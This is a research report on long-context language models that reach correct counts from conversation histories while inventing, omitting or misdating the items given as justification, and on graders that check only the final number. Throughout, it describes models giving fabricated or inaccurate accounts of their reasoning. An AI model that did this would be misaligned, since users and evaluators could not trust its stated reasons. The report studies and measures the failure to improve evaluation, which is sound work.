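# Correct counts with fabricated justifications in long-context language models

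## What does it mean to count correctly and invent the reasons?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, can now carry on a conversation for months, and users ask about things they said earlier. Many of these questions have a number as the answer, such as how many books the user finished, how many doctor's appointments they had, or how much a trip cost. A model sometimes gets the number right but supports it with events, dates or items that are partly or wholly absent from the conversation. Researchers call unsupported model output hallucination, and here it occurs in the reasons given for a correct answer.

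In a hypothetical case, a user mentions four concerts over a year of chats: a jazz trio in March, a folk festival in May, a stadium show in July and a string quartet in October. In December the user asks how many concerts they mentioned this year. The model answers four, and lists the jazz trio, the folk festival, the stadium show and a symphony in November. The user never mentioned a symphony, and the answer omits the string quartet. The total is still correct because the invented concert offsets the omitted one.

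The true set is the four concerts the user actually mentioned, and the stated list is the four the model names. The justification is everything the model gives in support of the number, including the stated list and any details, quotations and steps of reasoning.

A published test shows that a model can invent a list of items even when it has been given the entire history. In *VoxMem*, Sethu, Holden and colleagues (2026) gave audio language models whole histories of spoken conversations and printed some of the failures. One question required Gemini 3.8 Flash to compare the background sounds in two groups of sessions. The model replied that three sessions had kitchen noises and three were quiet, so the groups were equal. That verdict was wrong, and neither the kitchen noises nor the counts of three matched anything in the conversation. The relevant sessions contained an engine and a hen. Sethu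 and colleagues audited only incorrect responses, so their cases could not include a correct total justified by a false list.

### The full-history setting

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. If a conversation fits in the window, a developer can give the model all of it, with the question at the end. In this full-history setting, the model works from the conversation itself, without a search step or summary. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, pose their test questions this way, as the next turn of the conversation. Their conversations run from 100,000 to 10 million tokens, but the largest context windows they mention hold 1 million, so the longest conversations would not fit.

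The usual alternative is retrieval, in which a search program picks out passages that look relevant and gives the model only those. This can also produce a wrong count, because the search can miss passages the model needs. *ETAMem* (2026), a paper on one such memory system, describes a question about fruits for which the search found most of the relevant conversations but missed the one from May 25, which held the third fruit. *SAGE* (2026), on another system, describes a user who attends five fitness classes in a typical week and mentions them in different sessions. The search returned only the Monday class.

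Neither explanation applies in the full-history setting. If the string quartet is missing from the answer, the model left it out even though it was in the input.

A model can miscount even when it has all the evidence. In a second example from *SAGE*, the search found every relevant item (17 poems, 5 short stories and one piece for a writing challenge), but the system still failed to reach 23. In *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B a complete log of 150 steps taken by an AI agent and asked how often each type of action occurred. It miscounted five of the eight types. Every step in the log is explicit and follows a fixed format, so there is little reason to expect counting to be easier in a conversation, which is less tidy.

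A "full" history is also worth checking for missing sessions. In *MemStrata*, Yadav (2026) ran a full-history test on 500 histories averaging 108,556 tokens. Under the length limit he first registered, 35 of them lost their oldest sessions, and he reran those with a larger window. When a history has been trimmed, the model may omit a concert because it never received that part of the history.

### Counting questions in LongMemEval

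Yadav's histories come from a public benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers, which Wu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *LongMemEval* (2025). Each of its 500 questions has its own chat history. In the standard version, a history is about 115,000 tokens long, roughly the length of a novel. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) reports that each contains about 40 to 60 dated sessions. For 30 of the questions, the history doesn't contain the answer, and the model should decline to answer.

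The answer to a counting question is the number, or the sum, of items scattered through the history. One example from Wu and colleagues is "How many musical instruments do I currently own?" The answer is 4, but the user never states it. In one session they want a technician for their Korg B1 piano. Elsewhere they mention playing a black Fender Stratocaster a lot lately, having had a Yamaha acoustic guitar for about eight years, and thinking of selling an old Pearl drum set. To answer correctly, a model has to recognise each remark as evidence of ownership, decide that a drum set the user might sell still counts, and ignore everything else.

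Wu and colleagues deliberately made the evidence indirect. They had a language model play the user and told it to mention each fact only in passing, for instance by asking about car insurance instead of announcing a new car. Human annotators then checked and edited the sessions that contain the evidence. Other questions require addition, such as working out that a user who works 40 hours in an average week and 10 more in peak season works 50 hours in a peak week. In all, 133 questions combine information from several sessions, though not all of them ask for a count, and the evidence for a single question can be spread across as many as six sessions.

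The benchmark's annotators recorded where each piece of evidence sits, so the true set for the instrument question is available even though the reference answer is just "4". Wu and colleagues tested several prompts and recommend one that instructs the model to extract the relevant information before reasoning to an answer. Responses to that prompt normally justify the answer with a list that someone could check.

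The benchmark also has a short version that contains only the sessions with the evidence, an average of 1.9 per question. Results on this version are easy to confuse with full-history results. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* describes one system whose published run log and result file list the short version as the input, so the paper treats the system's test conditions as different from the standard version's.

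Models now usually answer correctly when given the complete histories. In the original tests, GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly when given only the evidence sessions and 60.6% when given the full history. *Chain-of-Memory* (2026) reports 89.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the full history, and 86.5% on the questions that combine sessions. Yadav's untrimmed run, in October 2026, scored 464 out of 500 with a model small enough to run locally. These studies used different graders, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is clear enough. The scores don't measure whether the reasons given for a correct number or fact are true.

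### Faithful to the history, or to the model's own reasoning

"Faithful" has two meanings in this literature. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark for step-by-step reasoning over documents given to the model as input, distinguishes them. A reasoning step is context-faithful if every claim in it is stated in the source or follows from it, and process-faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Pham and colleagues point out that a step can have either property without the other, and the concert example shows how.

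If the model internally gathered four candidates, including the symphony, and counted them, then its stated list is process-faithful because it accurately describes where the "four" came from. The list is still not context-faithful, because the user never mentioned a symphony.

In another version of the story, the user remarks in November that four concerts were plenty for one year, and the model takes its number from that remark. It then fills in a list, and this time the list is correct: jazz trio, folk festival, stadium show, string quartet. Every claim is in the history, so the justification is context-faithful. But if the model presents the list as the way it arrived at four, that is false, because the list played no part in producing the number.

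In the original case, the model may have counted the symphony, or it may have reached four some other way and added the symphony to fill out the list. The answer would read the same either way. Anyone with the conversation can test context-faithfulness by searching it for a symphony, but testing process-faithfulness requires experiments on the model, such as altering the written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

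A justification is invented, or fabricated, if it makes a claim that is not in the history and does not follow from it. The term implies nothing about the model's intent and does not establish how the model reached its count.

### Where the failure sits

The number can be right or wrong, and so can the reasons, which gives four combinations. In the concert case they look like this:

| | Every claim in the justification is supported | At least one claim is unsupported |
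|---|---|---|
| **Number right** | "Four", with the four real concerts | "Four", with three real concerts and the symphony |
| **Number wrong** | "Three", with three real concerts and no string quartet | "Five", with the four real concerts and the symphony |

This report is about the top right cell, where the count is correct but the justification is fabricated. Pham and colleagues found many equivalent cases in document question answering. The kitchen noises from *VoxMem* belong in the bottom right cell because the answer is also wrong, which at least gives someone a reason to look more closely.

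A response that gives only a number doesn't fit in the table, because it contains no reasons to check. In another failure from *VoxMem*, a model answered only "2" when three sessions qualified.

### Four faults in a justification

Several different things can go wrong in a justification, and they call for different checks.

The symphony is an invented item, an event in the stated list that is not in the history. A model can also list a real event that does not qualify, such as a concert the user bought tickets for but did not attend. This mistake is harder to spot because a search of the conversation will find the concert. *VoxMem* also includes an example of this mistake. A model reported that ten chats met a condition about who was speaking. Ten sessions did discuss the topic, but only two met the condition.

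A model can also list the right items but invent details about them. For example, a user might write, in a session dated Tuesday, May 16, that they went to a folk festival "last weekend", which means the festival was on May 13, May 14 or both. If the model writes "folk festival, May 14", it identifies the right event but gives a date that the history does not establish. The list can match the true set exactly, and the count can be right without errors cancelling out, even though the justification contains an unsupported claim.

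Yadav found many errors of this type on LoCoMo, a different benchmark of long conversations. He reviewed 30 answers that a grader had passed when comparing them with the expected answer but failed when it could see the conversation. In 27 of them the core answer was right, and 25 added a detail that the conversation does not support, most often an exact date where the speaker had said only "last week" or "last year". The answers came from a retrieval system, and he chose them because they had failed, so they illustrate the error but do not show how often it occurs in full-history counts.

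Omissions are harder to catch because they leave no false sentence to check. Someone who checks each named concert against the history will confirm the jazz trio, the folk festival and the stadium show, but nothing in those entries points to the missing string quartet. The nearest category in *GRACE* is evidence neglect, which includes steps that wrongly describe information as missing. A silent omission contains no such statement, so the checker needs the true set or a second pass through the whole conversation to find it.

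The remaining fault is a mismatch between the stated number and the length of the list, which a reader can see without the history. For example, a model might answer "four" but name three concerts, or five. If it names three real concerts and leaves out the string quartet, the number is right, but the list is one concert too short to support it. Nothing in that response is fabricated, so it falls just outside the subject. If the model instead names all four real concerts plus the symphony, the response has both a mismatch and an invention, and a grader who looks only at the number will mark it correct.

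## How can a wrong list give the right number, or nearly the right one?

In the concert example, the model named one concert that the user never mentioned and left out one that they did, and the total came out right. To see why, compare the stated list with the true set. Some items appear in both. Extra items appear only on the list, and missed items appear only in the true set. The length of the list is the shared items plus the extra ones, and the true count is the shared items plus the missed ones. Subtract the second from the first, and the shared items drop out:

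count error = extra items − missed items

Yang and colleagues give this identity in their analysis of TallyMem, a system in which a language model writes a query and an ordinary program runs it over the log of an agent's steps. They illustrate it with a six-step log and the question of how many times the agent successfully opened something. The right steps are 1, 4 and 6, but the query selects 1, 3 and 4. Step 3 is extra, because the agent tried to open something and failed, and step 6 is missing. One extra step minus one missing step is zero, so both counts are 3.

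That log is a made-up example, but the identity holds for any list, however the model produced it. Every extra item adds one to the count, whether it is the failed attempt at step 3, the invented symphony, or a duplicate. If the user mentions the same folk festival in May and again in August, and the model lists it twice, the second entry is an extra item.

The identity also makes checking easier. When the number is right and matches the length of the list, the list must have as many extra items as missed ones. If a checker confirms that every entry is real, qualifies and appears only once, nothing can be missing. If the checker finds one extra entry, a real item must be missing too, but identifying it still requires going back to the history. This only works if the checker already knows the true count, as a benchmark's graders do and a user normally doesn't.

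If the stated number differs from the length of the list, the difference is a third term. A model can list three real concerts and still give the correct answer, "four", if it misses one concert and adds one to the count in the final step. Writing the final answer can introduce new errors, as Yang and colleagues warn, but it can also remove earlier ones. In one of their tests, 36 questions asked how many times an agent had modified a particular file. For 21 of these, the query also picked up steps where the agent had only viewed the file, but the model that read the results still answered 12 of the 21 correctly.

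### Cancellation needs both kinds of error

Errors can cancel only if a model both omits items and adds wrong ones in the same answer. A model that only omits items undercounts whenever it makes a mistake, and one that only adds them overcounts, so for either model a right count means a right list, as long as the stated count matches the list's length.

Models do err in both directions. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, gave models a long inventory of one person's belongings, with distractors such as the number of the same items that other people own. Some questions asked for the combined total of two classes of object. On these, the models' errors split as follows:

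| Model | Counted too many | Counted too few |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 53.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.5% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o | 17.5% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.0% | 15.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | 1.5% | 8.5% |

These are 2025 results from models that their makers have since replaced, so the error rates are out of date. The difference in direction still shows that the balance between adding and omitting depends on the model. But the percentages are net errors, so they don't show whether a model made both kinds of error in a single answer. An answer that is two too high could contain two extra objects, or five extra objects and three omissions.

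Qwen3-32B made errors in both directions in a single response about a 150-step log that Yang and colleagues gave it. It miscounted five action types, four too low and one too high. It reported 70 "go" actions when there were 77, for instance, and 6 "examine" actions when there were 5. These were separate counts, so the errors didn't cancel. If the question had asked for "go" and "examine" actions together, the same errors would have given 76 instead of 82, because the extra "examine" action would have offset one of the seven missing "go" actions.

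### How often would the errors cancel?

A hypothetical example gives a sense of scale, though its rates don't describe any real model. Suppose that five items in the history satisfy the question, and that the model misses each one with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the number of false items it adds, whether invented or wrongly included, follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.5. This distribution is the standard choice for counting rare, unrelated events. The errors are independent, and the model always gives the length of its list as its count.

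The chance of missing nothing is 0.9⁵, or 0.590. The chance of missing exactly one item is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 0.328, because any of the five could be the one that the model misses. For false items, the chance of adding none is e^(−0.5), or 0.607. The chance of adding one is half of that, 0.303, and the chance of adding two is a quarter of 0.303, or 0.076. The count is right whenever the number of missed items equals the number of false ones. Since the errors are independent, the probability of each match is a product:

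| Items missed, and false items added | Chance of missing this many | Chance of adding this many | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.590 | 0.607 | 0.358 |
| 1 | 0.328 | 0.303 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 0.073 | 0.076 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.0001 |

The last column adds up to 0.463, so the count is right about 46% of the time. The list is right only in the top row. The other rows add up to 0.105, so about 23% of the right counts (0.105/0.463) come with a wrong list. Each of those lists contains at least one false item.

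Now suppose the grader also accepts answers that are off by one. An answer is one too high with probability 0.205, mostly because the model missed nothing and added one false item, and one too low with probability 0.222, mostly because the model missed one item and added nothing. The pass rate rises to 0.463 + 0.205 + 0.222, or about 89%. The chance of a fully correct list is still 0.358, so about 60% of the passing answers have a wrong list. About 22% of the passing answers have a list that omits one real item but contains nothing false, and about 37% have a list with at least one false item.

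The proportions get much worse for longer lists. With twenty true items instead of five, the same chance of missing each one, and an average of two false items instead of 0.5, the count is right about 21% of the time, and about 92% of those right counts come from a wrong list. The chance of a fully correct list is less than 2%, whereas there are many ways to miss two items and add two. Accuracy on real counting tasks also falls as aggregation load, the number of events a model must combine, increases. In this calculation, the remaining correct counts are also more likely to come from wrong lists.

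### When the errors are linked

Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation, and the result depends heavily on it. The table below keeps the averages at half a missed item and half a false item per answer and changes only how the errors occur together.

| How the errors occur | Count is right | Right counts with a wrong list |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 46% | 23% |
| Never both kinds in the same answer | 20% | 0% |
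| Every missed item has a false one in its place | 100% | 41% |
| The model misses all five items together or none | 55% | almost 0% |

The second row could describe a model that applies a narrow meaning of "concert" in some conversations, leaving out the string quartet because it played in a church, and a broad one in others, counting a friend's karaoke night. It never makes both kinds of error in the same conversation, so the errors never cancel and the count is right only when the list is right.

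In the third row, the model misidentifies real events. For example, it detects a classical concert in the autumn but reports a symphony in November when the user mentioned a string quartet in October. Count accuracy is most misleading here because it is perfect even though 41% of the lists are wrong. Something similar happens if a model generates a number first and then writes a list to fit it. If the number is right and the list has that many entries, each invented entry replaces a real one.

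In the last row, omissions come in clumps, for example because all five items are in one session and the model sometimes overlooks the whole session. The model is very unlikely to make up for this by adding exactly five extra items by chance, so almost none of the right counts depend on cancellation.

Real models probably mix these patterns. Count accuracy alone can't reveal the mixture, and neither can the average count error, which is zero in all four rows.

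### Sums can go wrong in more ways

When the answer is a sum, each item has an amount, and that amount can be wrong even if the item is real. The error in the total is the amounts of the extra items, minus the amounts of the missed items, plus any errors in the amounts of the real items listed.

The last kind of error explains the wrong total in a LongMemEval question about the user's 17 poems, 5 short stories and 1 challenge piece. *SAGE* reports that the system answered 24 instead of 23 because it inflated the number of short stories. All three categories in that answer were real, and only an amount was wrong.

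A second mistake could have made the total correct. If the model had counted six short stories and forgotten the challenge piece, it would have reached 17 + 6 = 23. It would also have reached 23 with 16 poems, 6 stories and 1 challenge piece. There are 231 ways to split 23 into positive whole-number counts of poems, stories and challenge pieces, and only one matches the conversation. A grader who checks only the total will accept any of them.

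Errors are less likely to cancel out when the amounts are irregular. If a user's trip cost $412.60 for flights, $388.15 for a hotel and $97.40 for trains, a model that invents one expense and omits another is unlikely to reach the correct total of $898.15 by chance. So if the total is right to the cent but the listed expenses are wrong, the model may well have taken the total from elsewhere, such as a message where the user stated it. Errors in small round amounts, such as hours of exercise or numbers of books, are much more likely to cancel out by chance.

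### Right by guessing

A model can also give the right number without a relevant list. Many of the counts people ask about in conversations are small. The answer to LongMemEval's instrument question is 4, and *SAGE* discusses three other questions, about magazine issues, films and fitness classes, each with the answer 5. A model that has learned that such answers are usually between 2 and 5 will sometimes be right without reading anything, and any list it then adds is made up.

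Researchers usually measure this with a baseline, a score that requires no understanding of the history. One option is to ask the questions without the history, so that no right answer can have come from it. When Yang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B, it answered 95 of 630 questions correctly, or 15%. Some of the questions were about when something changed or what state it was in, so 15% isn't the guessing rate for counts alone.

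*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether models can combine information from across a long input. In one part, models answer questions about the labels of many short texts, such as how many are positive. The baseline for numerical questions divides the number of texts by the number of possible labels, so for 100 reviews and two labels it gives 50. The benchmark also varies the mix of labels so that a model can't rely on knowing the usual proportions.

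For questions about conversations, a simpler baseline would be to give the most common answer every time. Suppose that the true count is 2 for 25% of a benchmark's questions, 3 for 35%, 4 for 25% and 5 for 15%. A program that always answers "3" would score 35% without reading the conversations, or 85% if answers that are off by one also count as correct. A model that scored 60% would be modestly better than this baseline under the strict rule and well below it under the lenient one. These shares are invented too, but a benchmark's publishers can easily work out the real ones from the answer key.

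### Partial credit for near misses

Exact match, the strictest way to score a number, gives credit only if the answer equals the reference. On hard counts, this discards useful information. If the true count is 60, a model that answers 59 and a model that answers 20 both score zero, although the first is clearly doing something right. *Time to Revisit Exact Match* (2025), a paper on questions about time, argues for measures that reflect the size of an error. One of its examples is medication directions, where existing metrics don't distinguish an acceptable error from a lethal one.

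For this reason, Bertsch and colleagues give partial credit for numerical answers. The score is 0.75 raised to the power of the absolute error, so an exact answer scores 1, a miss by one scores 0.75, by two about 0.56 and by ten about 0.06. Other kinds of answer, such as dates and labels, still need an exact match. When a question requires a model to classify hundreds of texts, this rule can show steady improvement long before the model gets many totals exactly right, so it is a reasonable way to track progress in counting.

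But the score is weak evidence about the list behind the number. An answer that is one too high could come from one extra item, or from four extra items and three missed ones. In the five-item calculation with independent errors, the simulated model would average 0.84 under the OOLONG rule, although its list is fully correct only 36% of the time. Always answering "3" in the guessing example would average 0.81.

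Near-miss credit is especially problematic for small numbers. If the user attended no concerts but the model answers "one" and describes it, the OOLONG formula would give the answer 0.75 because it is off by only one, even though the whole justification is invented. A near miss can also come from relying on an outdated fact rather than from miscounting. *SAGE* describes a question about how many Marvel films a user had watched in the last three months. The system answered 4 instead of 5 because its search had found an older session that mentioned four films and missed a later one with the updated number. A rule that accepts errors of one would hide this mistake.

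LongMemEval has a narrower allowance. *LYCHEEMEMORY V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reprints the official instructions for the language model that grades the answers. Only the instructions for temporal reasoning questions tell the grader to "not penalize off-by-one errors for the number of days", and they extend this to questions that ask for a number of "days/weeks/months, etc." The standard instructions have no such line, so an answer of three or five instruments should be marked wrong. None of the versions shows the grader the conversation.

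Leniency about time spans is reasonable because people count them in two ways. In another example from *SAGE*, a user bought running shoes on January 10 and their shoelaces broke on January 24. The gap is 14 days, or 15 if both the first and the last day count. Some of LongMemEval's reference answers explicitly accept both counts. One, shown on a results page from the software company Vectorize, gives 7 days and adds that 8 days, "including the last day", is also acceptable. Counts of instruments or concerts don't have this ambiguity, so being off by one means that the model got at least one item wrong or added them up incorrectly.

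Graders may accept near misses even when the rule calls for the exact number. In one of their tests, Yang and colleagues used a language model as the grader and also extracted the answers with a fixed program. The two disagreed on 47 of 3,870 answers, and the researchers read all 47. In 36 of them, the grader had accepted a wrong answer, typically a count that was one or two too low. Correcting the disagreements lowered the accuracy of full-history reading from 49.3% to 47.0%. The effect is small, but a count reported as "correct" may not be exactly right.

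## How can a correct answer be scored separately from a faithful justification?

To score the reasons separately from the number, a grader must read the conversation, and the usual graders can't. On the main benchmarks, the grader is a language model that receives only the question, the expected answer and the response. If the expected answer is "4" and the response says the user went to a symphony, this reference-only grader can check the number but not the symphony. A source-aware grader, which can be a person or a model, also receives the conversation and checks each claim in the response against it.

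### What the common graders receive

For LongMemEval, Wu and colleagues instruct the grader to "answer yes if the response contains the correct answer". The grader then receives the question, the expected answer and the response, and replies yes or no. Li and colleagues used the same instructions and capped the reply at ten tokens, so it contains no other assessment of the response.

Some expected answers include more than a number. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* works through a question about how many different doctors the user visited. The expected answer is three, with their specialties: primary care, ENT and dermatology. A grader with that answer could notice an invented cardiologist, but its instructions don't cover extra claims. The instructions also give credit to a response that contains all the intermediate steps to the right answer, so a response that lists the user's four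 instruments but gives the total as five could pass.

Wu and colleagues compared this grader with human experts on 30 questions of each type, using responses from two models. The grader was right 98% of the time for one model and 97% for the other, and it made no mistakes on the 60 responses that combined several sessions. This is good evidence that it can recognise a correct answer, but not that it can judge a justification, because the comparison covered only whether the answer was correct.

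LoCoMo's grading is looser. According to *Synthius-Mem* (2026), the original benchmark scored responses by word overlap with the expected answer, which penalises paraphrases, and developers of memory systems have since switched to model graders. In the prompt that Li and colleagues reprint, the grader should be "generous" and accept a response "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". *SimpleMem* (2026) uses nearly the same wording to grade LongMemEval, so two LongMemEval scores can come from quite different standards.

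Being on the same topic is a very low bar for a count, since "You went to several concerts, including a jazz trio" would meet it. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) tested the grader with deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 questions. The grader accepted 62.81% of vague, on-topic answers that missed every specific detail, but it caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date. A wrong count is a specific error, so the 89% figure is probably the better guide here, though it still implies that the grader accepts about one in nine wrong counts.

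*When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) deliberately withholds the retrieved passages from the grader, which keeps the correctness score separate from measures of how much the system searched. This is a reasonable design if readers remember that "correct" refers only to the final answer. The grading instructions in *RECON* (2026) are harder to defend because they allow "additional correct detail" in a response, but the grader has no source to check it against. The grader can reject details that contradict the expected answer, but it can't tell whether other plausible details are true or made up.

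*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu et al., 2026), a benchmark for hallucinations in memory systems, also gives its question-answering grader the key facts needed to reach the expected answer, so the grader could detect that the symphony isn't one of the four concerts. But under one of its rules, extra irrelevant information is not a hallucination if it leaves the conclusion unchanged. That rule is sensible for a stray remark about the weather, but in a counting question it can excuse many of the errors in a justification. The answer is still four if the model dates the folk festival to May 14 or replaces the string quartet with a symphony. Two careful graders could disagree about the response with the symphony, because another rule requires every element of a multi-part answer to be present and correct.

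Chen and colleagues use a stricter prompt to grade the memories a system stores. The grader receives the dialogue, breaks each memory into its smallest factual claims and checks whether the dialogue supports each one. A memory scores 2 if every claim has support, 1 if only some do and 0 if none do. "Folk festival, May 14" would score 1, because the dialogue includes the festival but not the exact date. Researchers could apply this source-aware grading just as easily to the list in an answer.

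### Graders also accept wrong numbers

Reference-only graders can be wrong even about the number. In tests by Yang and colleagues, one accepted 36 wrong answers. Some were not near misses, such as claims that a file was never modified or created when the log recorded that it had been. When a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, answered the same questions, the researchers read 103 of the graded answers and found that the grader had accepted 47 wrong ones.

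Correcting these grading mistakes lowered the score for full-history reading but left TallyMem's at 93.8%. A system that makes more errors gives a lenient grader more chances to miss one, so lenient grading makes the gap between an error-prone system and a more accurate one look smaller than it is.

A model grader can also give different verdicts on the same answers. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* reports that grading the same 500 answers again changed three verdicts. Changing the grader reversed the order of two systems. GPT-4o marked 479 and 474 of their answers correct, while Sonnet 5.5 marked 469 and 471 correct. When the answer is a count, a short program can compare the numbers and will give the same verdict every time, so the model grader is needed only for the justification.

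### A protocol for counting questions

Most parts of a better test already exist in separate studies. Combined, they give a protocol with seven steps.

1. Write questions with a known true set. Yang and colleagues did this with a script that generated 645 questions from 16 templates and took the answers directly from the raw logs, without using a model. Conversations are too irregular for that, so the practical method is to plant events, as LongMemEval does, and record the turn where each one appears. Someone must then search the rest of the history for accidental matches. Half of LongMemEval's filler sessions are simulated chats about other parts of a user's life, and any of them could mention a concert.

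2. Ask for the number on its own line, followed by a list with one entry per item. Each entry should include a pointer to the relevant turn and a short quotation. The request for a list can itself change the number. When Yang and colleagues told models to list the relevant steps before answering, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose from 68.9% to 74.0%, while Qwen3-32B's hardly changed. The scores therefore describe the model's performance in this format and may not hold for a bare question.

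3. Score the number by exact match, with no credit for near misses. Choose the rule for extracting it before looking at any responses. Yang and colleagues changed their rule after reading some answers, as they disclose, and their program was still at fault in 11 of its 47 disagreements with the grader. It also matters which part of the response is scored. In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, one run on LoCoMo gained 2.02 points in word overlap when the score covered the full response. When it covered only the final answer line, the gain disappeared.

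4. Match the list to the true set. Precision is the share of listed items that belong to the true set, and recall is the share of the true set that appears on the list. In the concert example, both are 3/4. Each true item can match only one entry. If the number is right and equals the length of the list, precision and recall are always equal, because they have the same denominator. In other cases, both are needed. On the file-modification questions, where TallyMem's queries also picked up viewing steps, recall was 100% but precision was only 71.2%.

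5. Give each entry to a source-aware grader, which checks every date, place, name and quotation. It should answer two questions separately: whether the claim is true of the conversation, and whether the cited turn supports it. A model can describe a real concert correctly but point to the wrong message. That is a citation error, and the user did go to the concert.

6. Check that the stated number equals the length of the list. For a sum, have a program add up the listed amounts. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Number Citation Swaps*, had GPT-4.1-mini answer questions about financial reports and show the numbers it used. Its stated answer was right in 159 of 192 responses, but when a program did the arithmetic with the same numbers, 170 were right.

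7. Compare the source-aware grader with people who haven't seen its verdicts. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MEMGUARD*, report that people agreed with 93% of the labels that a model had assigned to memory errors. The test responses should include planted faults, such as an invented item or a shifted date, as well as harmless rewordings. Easy test cases aren't enough. In one experiment in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, the grader got all 288 control cases right, yet two versions of its instructions gave opposite verdicts on one question every time.

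This protocol tests whether a justification is context-faithful, not whether it is process-faithful.

### Three scores from one table

Once each response has a verdict on its number and another on its justification, it belongs in one of the four cells described earlier. Here is a made-up result for 200 questions:

| | Justification fully supported | At least one unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
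| **Number right** | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| **Number wrong** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Three scores summarise the table:

- accuracy = right answers ÷ all questions = 160/200 = 80%
- joint score = right answers with a fully supported justification ÷ all questions = 120/200 = 60%
- unsupported-when-correct rate = right answers with an unsupported claim ÷ right answers = 40/160 = 25%

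The joint score equals accuracy × (1 − unsupported-when-correct rate), so any two of these quantities determine the third. Here the joint score is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

A reference-only grader would report only the 80%. Suppose a second model gets 150 of the 200 numbers right and fully supports 147 of them. Its accuracy is only 75%, but its joint score is 73.5% and its unsupported-when-correct rate is 2%. The first model ranks higher on accuracy, although the second is much safer for anyone who plans to use the list.

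Every rate needs a stated denominator, because a paper could report any of three figures from the table as "the rate of unsupported justifications". Of the right answers, 25% have an unsupported claim. Right answers with an unsupported claim make up 20% of all responses, and 35% of all responses, right or wrong, have an unsupported claim.

The 25% comes from only 160 right answers, so it needs an interval. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for proportions because it works well with small samples and with rates near zero. For an observed share p among n answers, its limits are

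(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.25 and n = 160, the interval runs from about 19% to 32%. To narrow it to about three points on either side, a study would need around 800 right answers, or 1,000 questions at the same accuracy. LongMemEval's 133 multi-session questions are too few for that. If a model answered 115 of those correctly and 25% of its right answers had unsupported claims, the interval would be 18% to 34%.

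The formula also assumes the questions are independent. If a study asks several questions about each conversation, one misread conversation can produce several errors. In their comparisons, Yang and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole logs instead of single questions.

### When a supported list gives the wrong count

The ten responses in the bottom left cell give a wrong number, usually because they omit an item, but every claim in their justifications is true. For example, a model that lists the jazz trio, the folk festival and the stadium show and answers "three" has made no false claim about any concert. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is 75% because it omits one of the four correct items. A source-aware grader that checks only the listed items will find no errors, so it also needs to compare the list with the true set.

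If a model lists the same item twice, its count is too high even though the conversation supports each entry. Matching each true item only once catches the duplicate. The length check catches arithmetic errors, such as when a model lists four real concerts but writes "five".

The length check is also useful when the number is right. An answer of "four" with only three real concerts listed counts as supported here, so a study should report how many such cases it finds. It should also report how many responses have no list. Those fail the joint score because they offer no justification, but they still count as right answers in the unsupported-when-correct rate. A model could therefore lower that rate by leaving out its reasons.

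### Disputed categories and wrong answer keys

Some counts depend on what the question means. In the doctor question, the expected answer counts Dr. Patel once, although the user mentioned the doctor in two sessions, and leaves out a colonoscopy the user was only considering. Both choices seem right. Other cases are less clear. Yang and colleagues attributed 51 of TallyMem's errors to queries that didn't capture what the question meant, and judged that 26 of those errors reflected a defensible reading. For instance, "between Step 6 and Step 9" might or might not include steps 6 and 9.

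The simplest remedy is to state the rule in the question: "How many concerts did I attend in person, not counting ones I only planned to see?" If that would make the question too artificial, the answer key can contain two acceptable true sets, each with its own count. The model's number and list should then match the same set. A model that takes its count from a broad reading and its list from a narrow one hasn't justified its answer under either reading.

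Answer keys can also be wrong. Penfield Labs found 99 errors in LoCoMo's 1,540 expected answers, or 6.4%. One expected answer identifies a car as a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation refers only to "this beauty" and the image caption mentions a red sports car. The car's model came from an annotator's search for a stock photo, which the tested systems do not receive. Yang and colleagues examined 148 answers that the grader had marked wrong and found 29 that agreed with the log, where the reference answer was wrong.

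An error in the answer key can reward a model for fabricating an item. Suppose the key gives a count of five when the user attended four concerts. A model that lists the four real concerts is marked wrong, while one that adds an invented symphony is marked right. The protocol partly protects against such errors because two of its steps check the list independently. If an annotator missed a real concert, a model that lists it will appear to have an extra item when compared with the true set, but the source-aware grader will find support for it in the conversation. Before the scores are published, someone should read every case where the two checks disagree and every response in the "wrong but supported" cell.

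### Longer answers have more claims to get wrong

The joint score requires every claim to be supported, so a model that makes more claims can score lower even if each claim is just as reliable. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, a response with 5 claims is fully supported 90% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 67% of the time.

With a reference-only grader, length has the opposite effect. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* compares two sets of responses with median lengths of 129 and 522 characters, and notes that a longer response has more chances to contain the expected answer. A model that mentions both three and four concerts could get credit if either number is the expected answer. So switching between the two types of grader can change a ranking even if neither makes mistakes.

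A fixed response format removes much of the difference in how many claims models make. If every model must give one number and, for each item, a name, a turn and a quotation, two models that list four concerts make about the same number of claims. Reporting the share of individual claims that lack support also helps, because the joint score fails a response with one wrong date and a response with an invented list alike. But a fixed format doesn't show how much unrequested detail a model would add, and many inventions in ordinary use may occur in those details. A thorough study would test both fixed and open formats.

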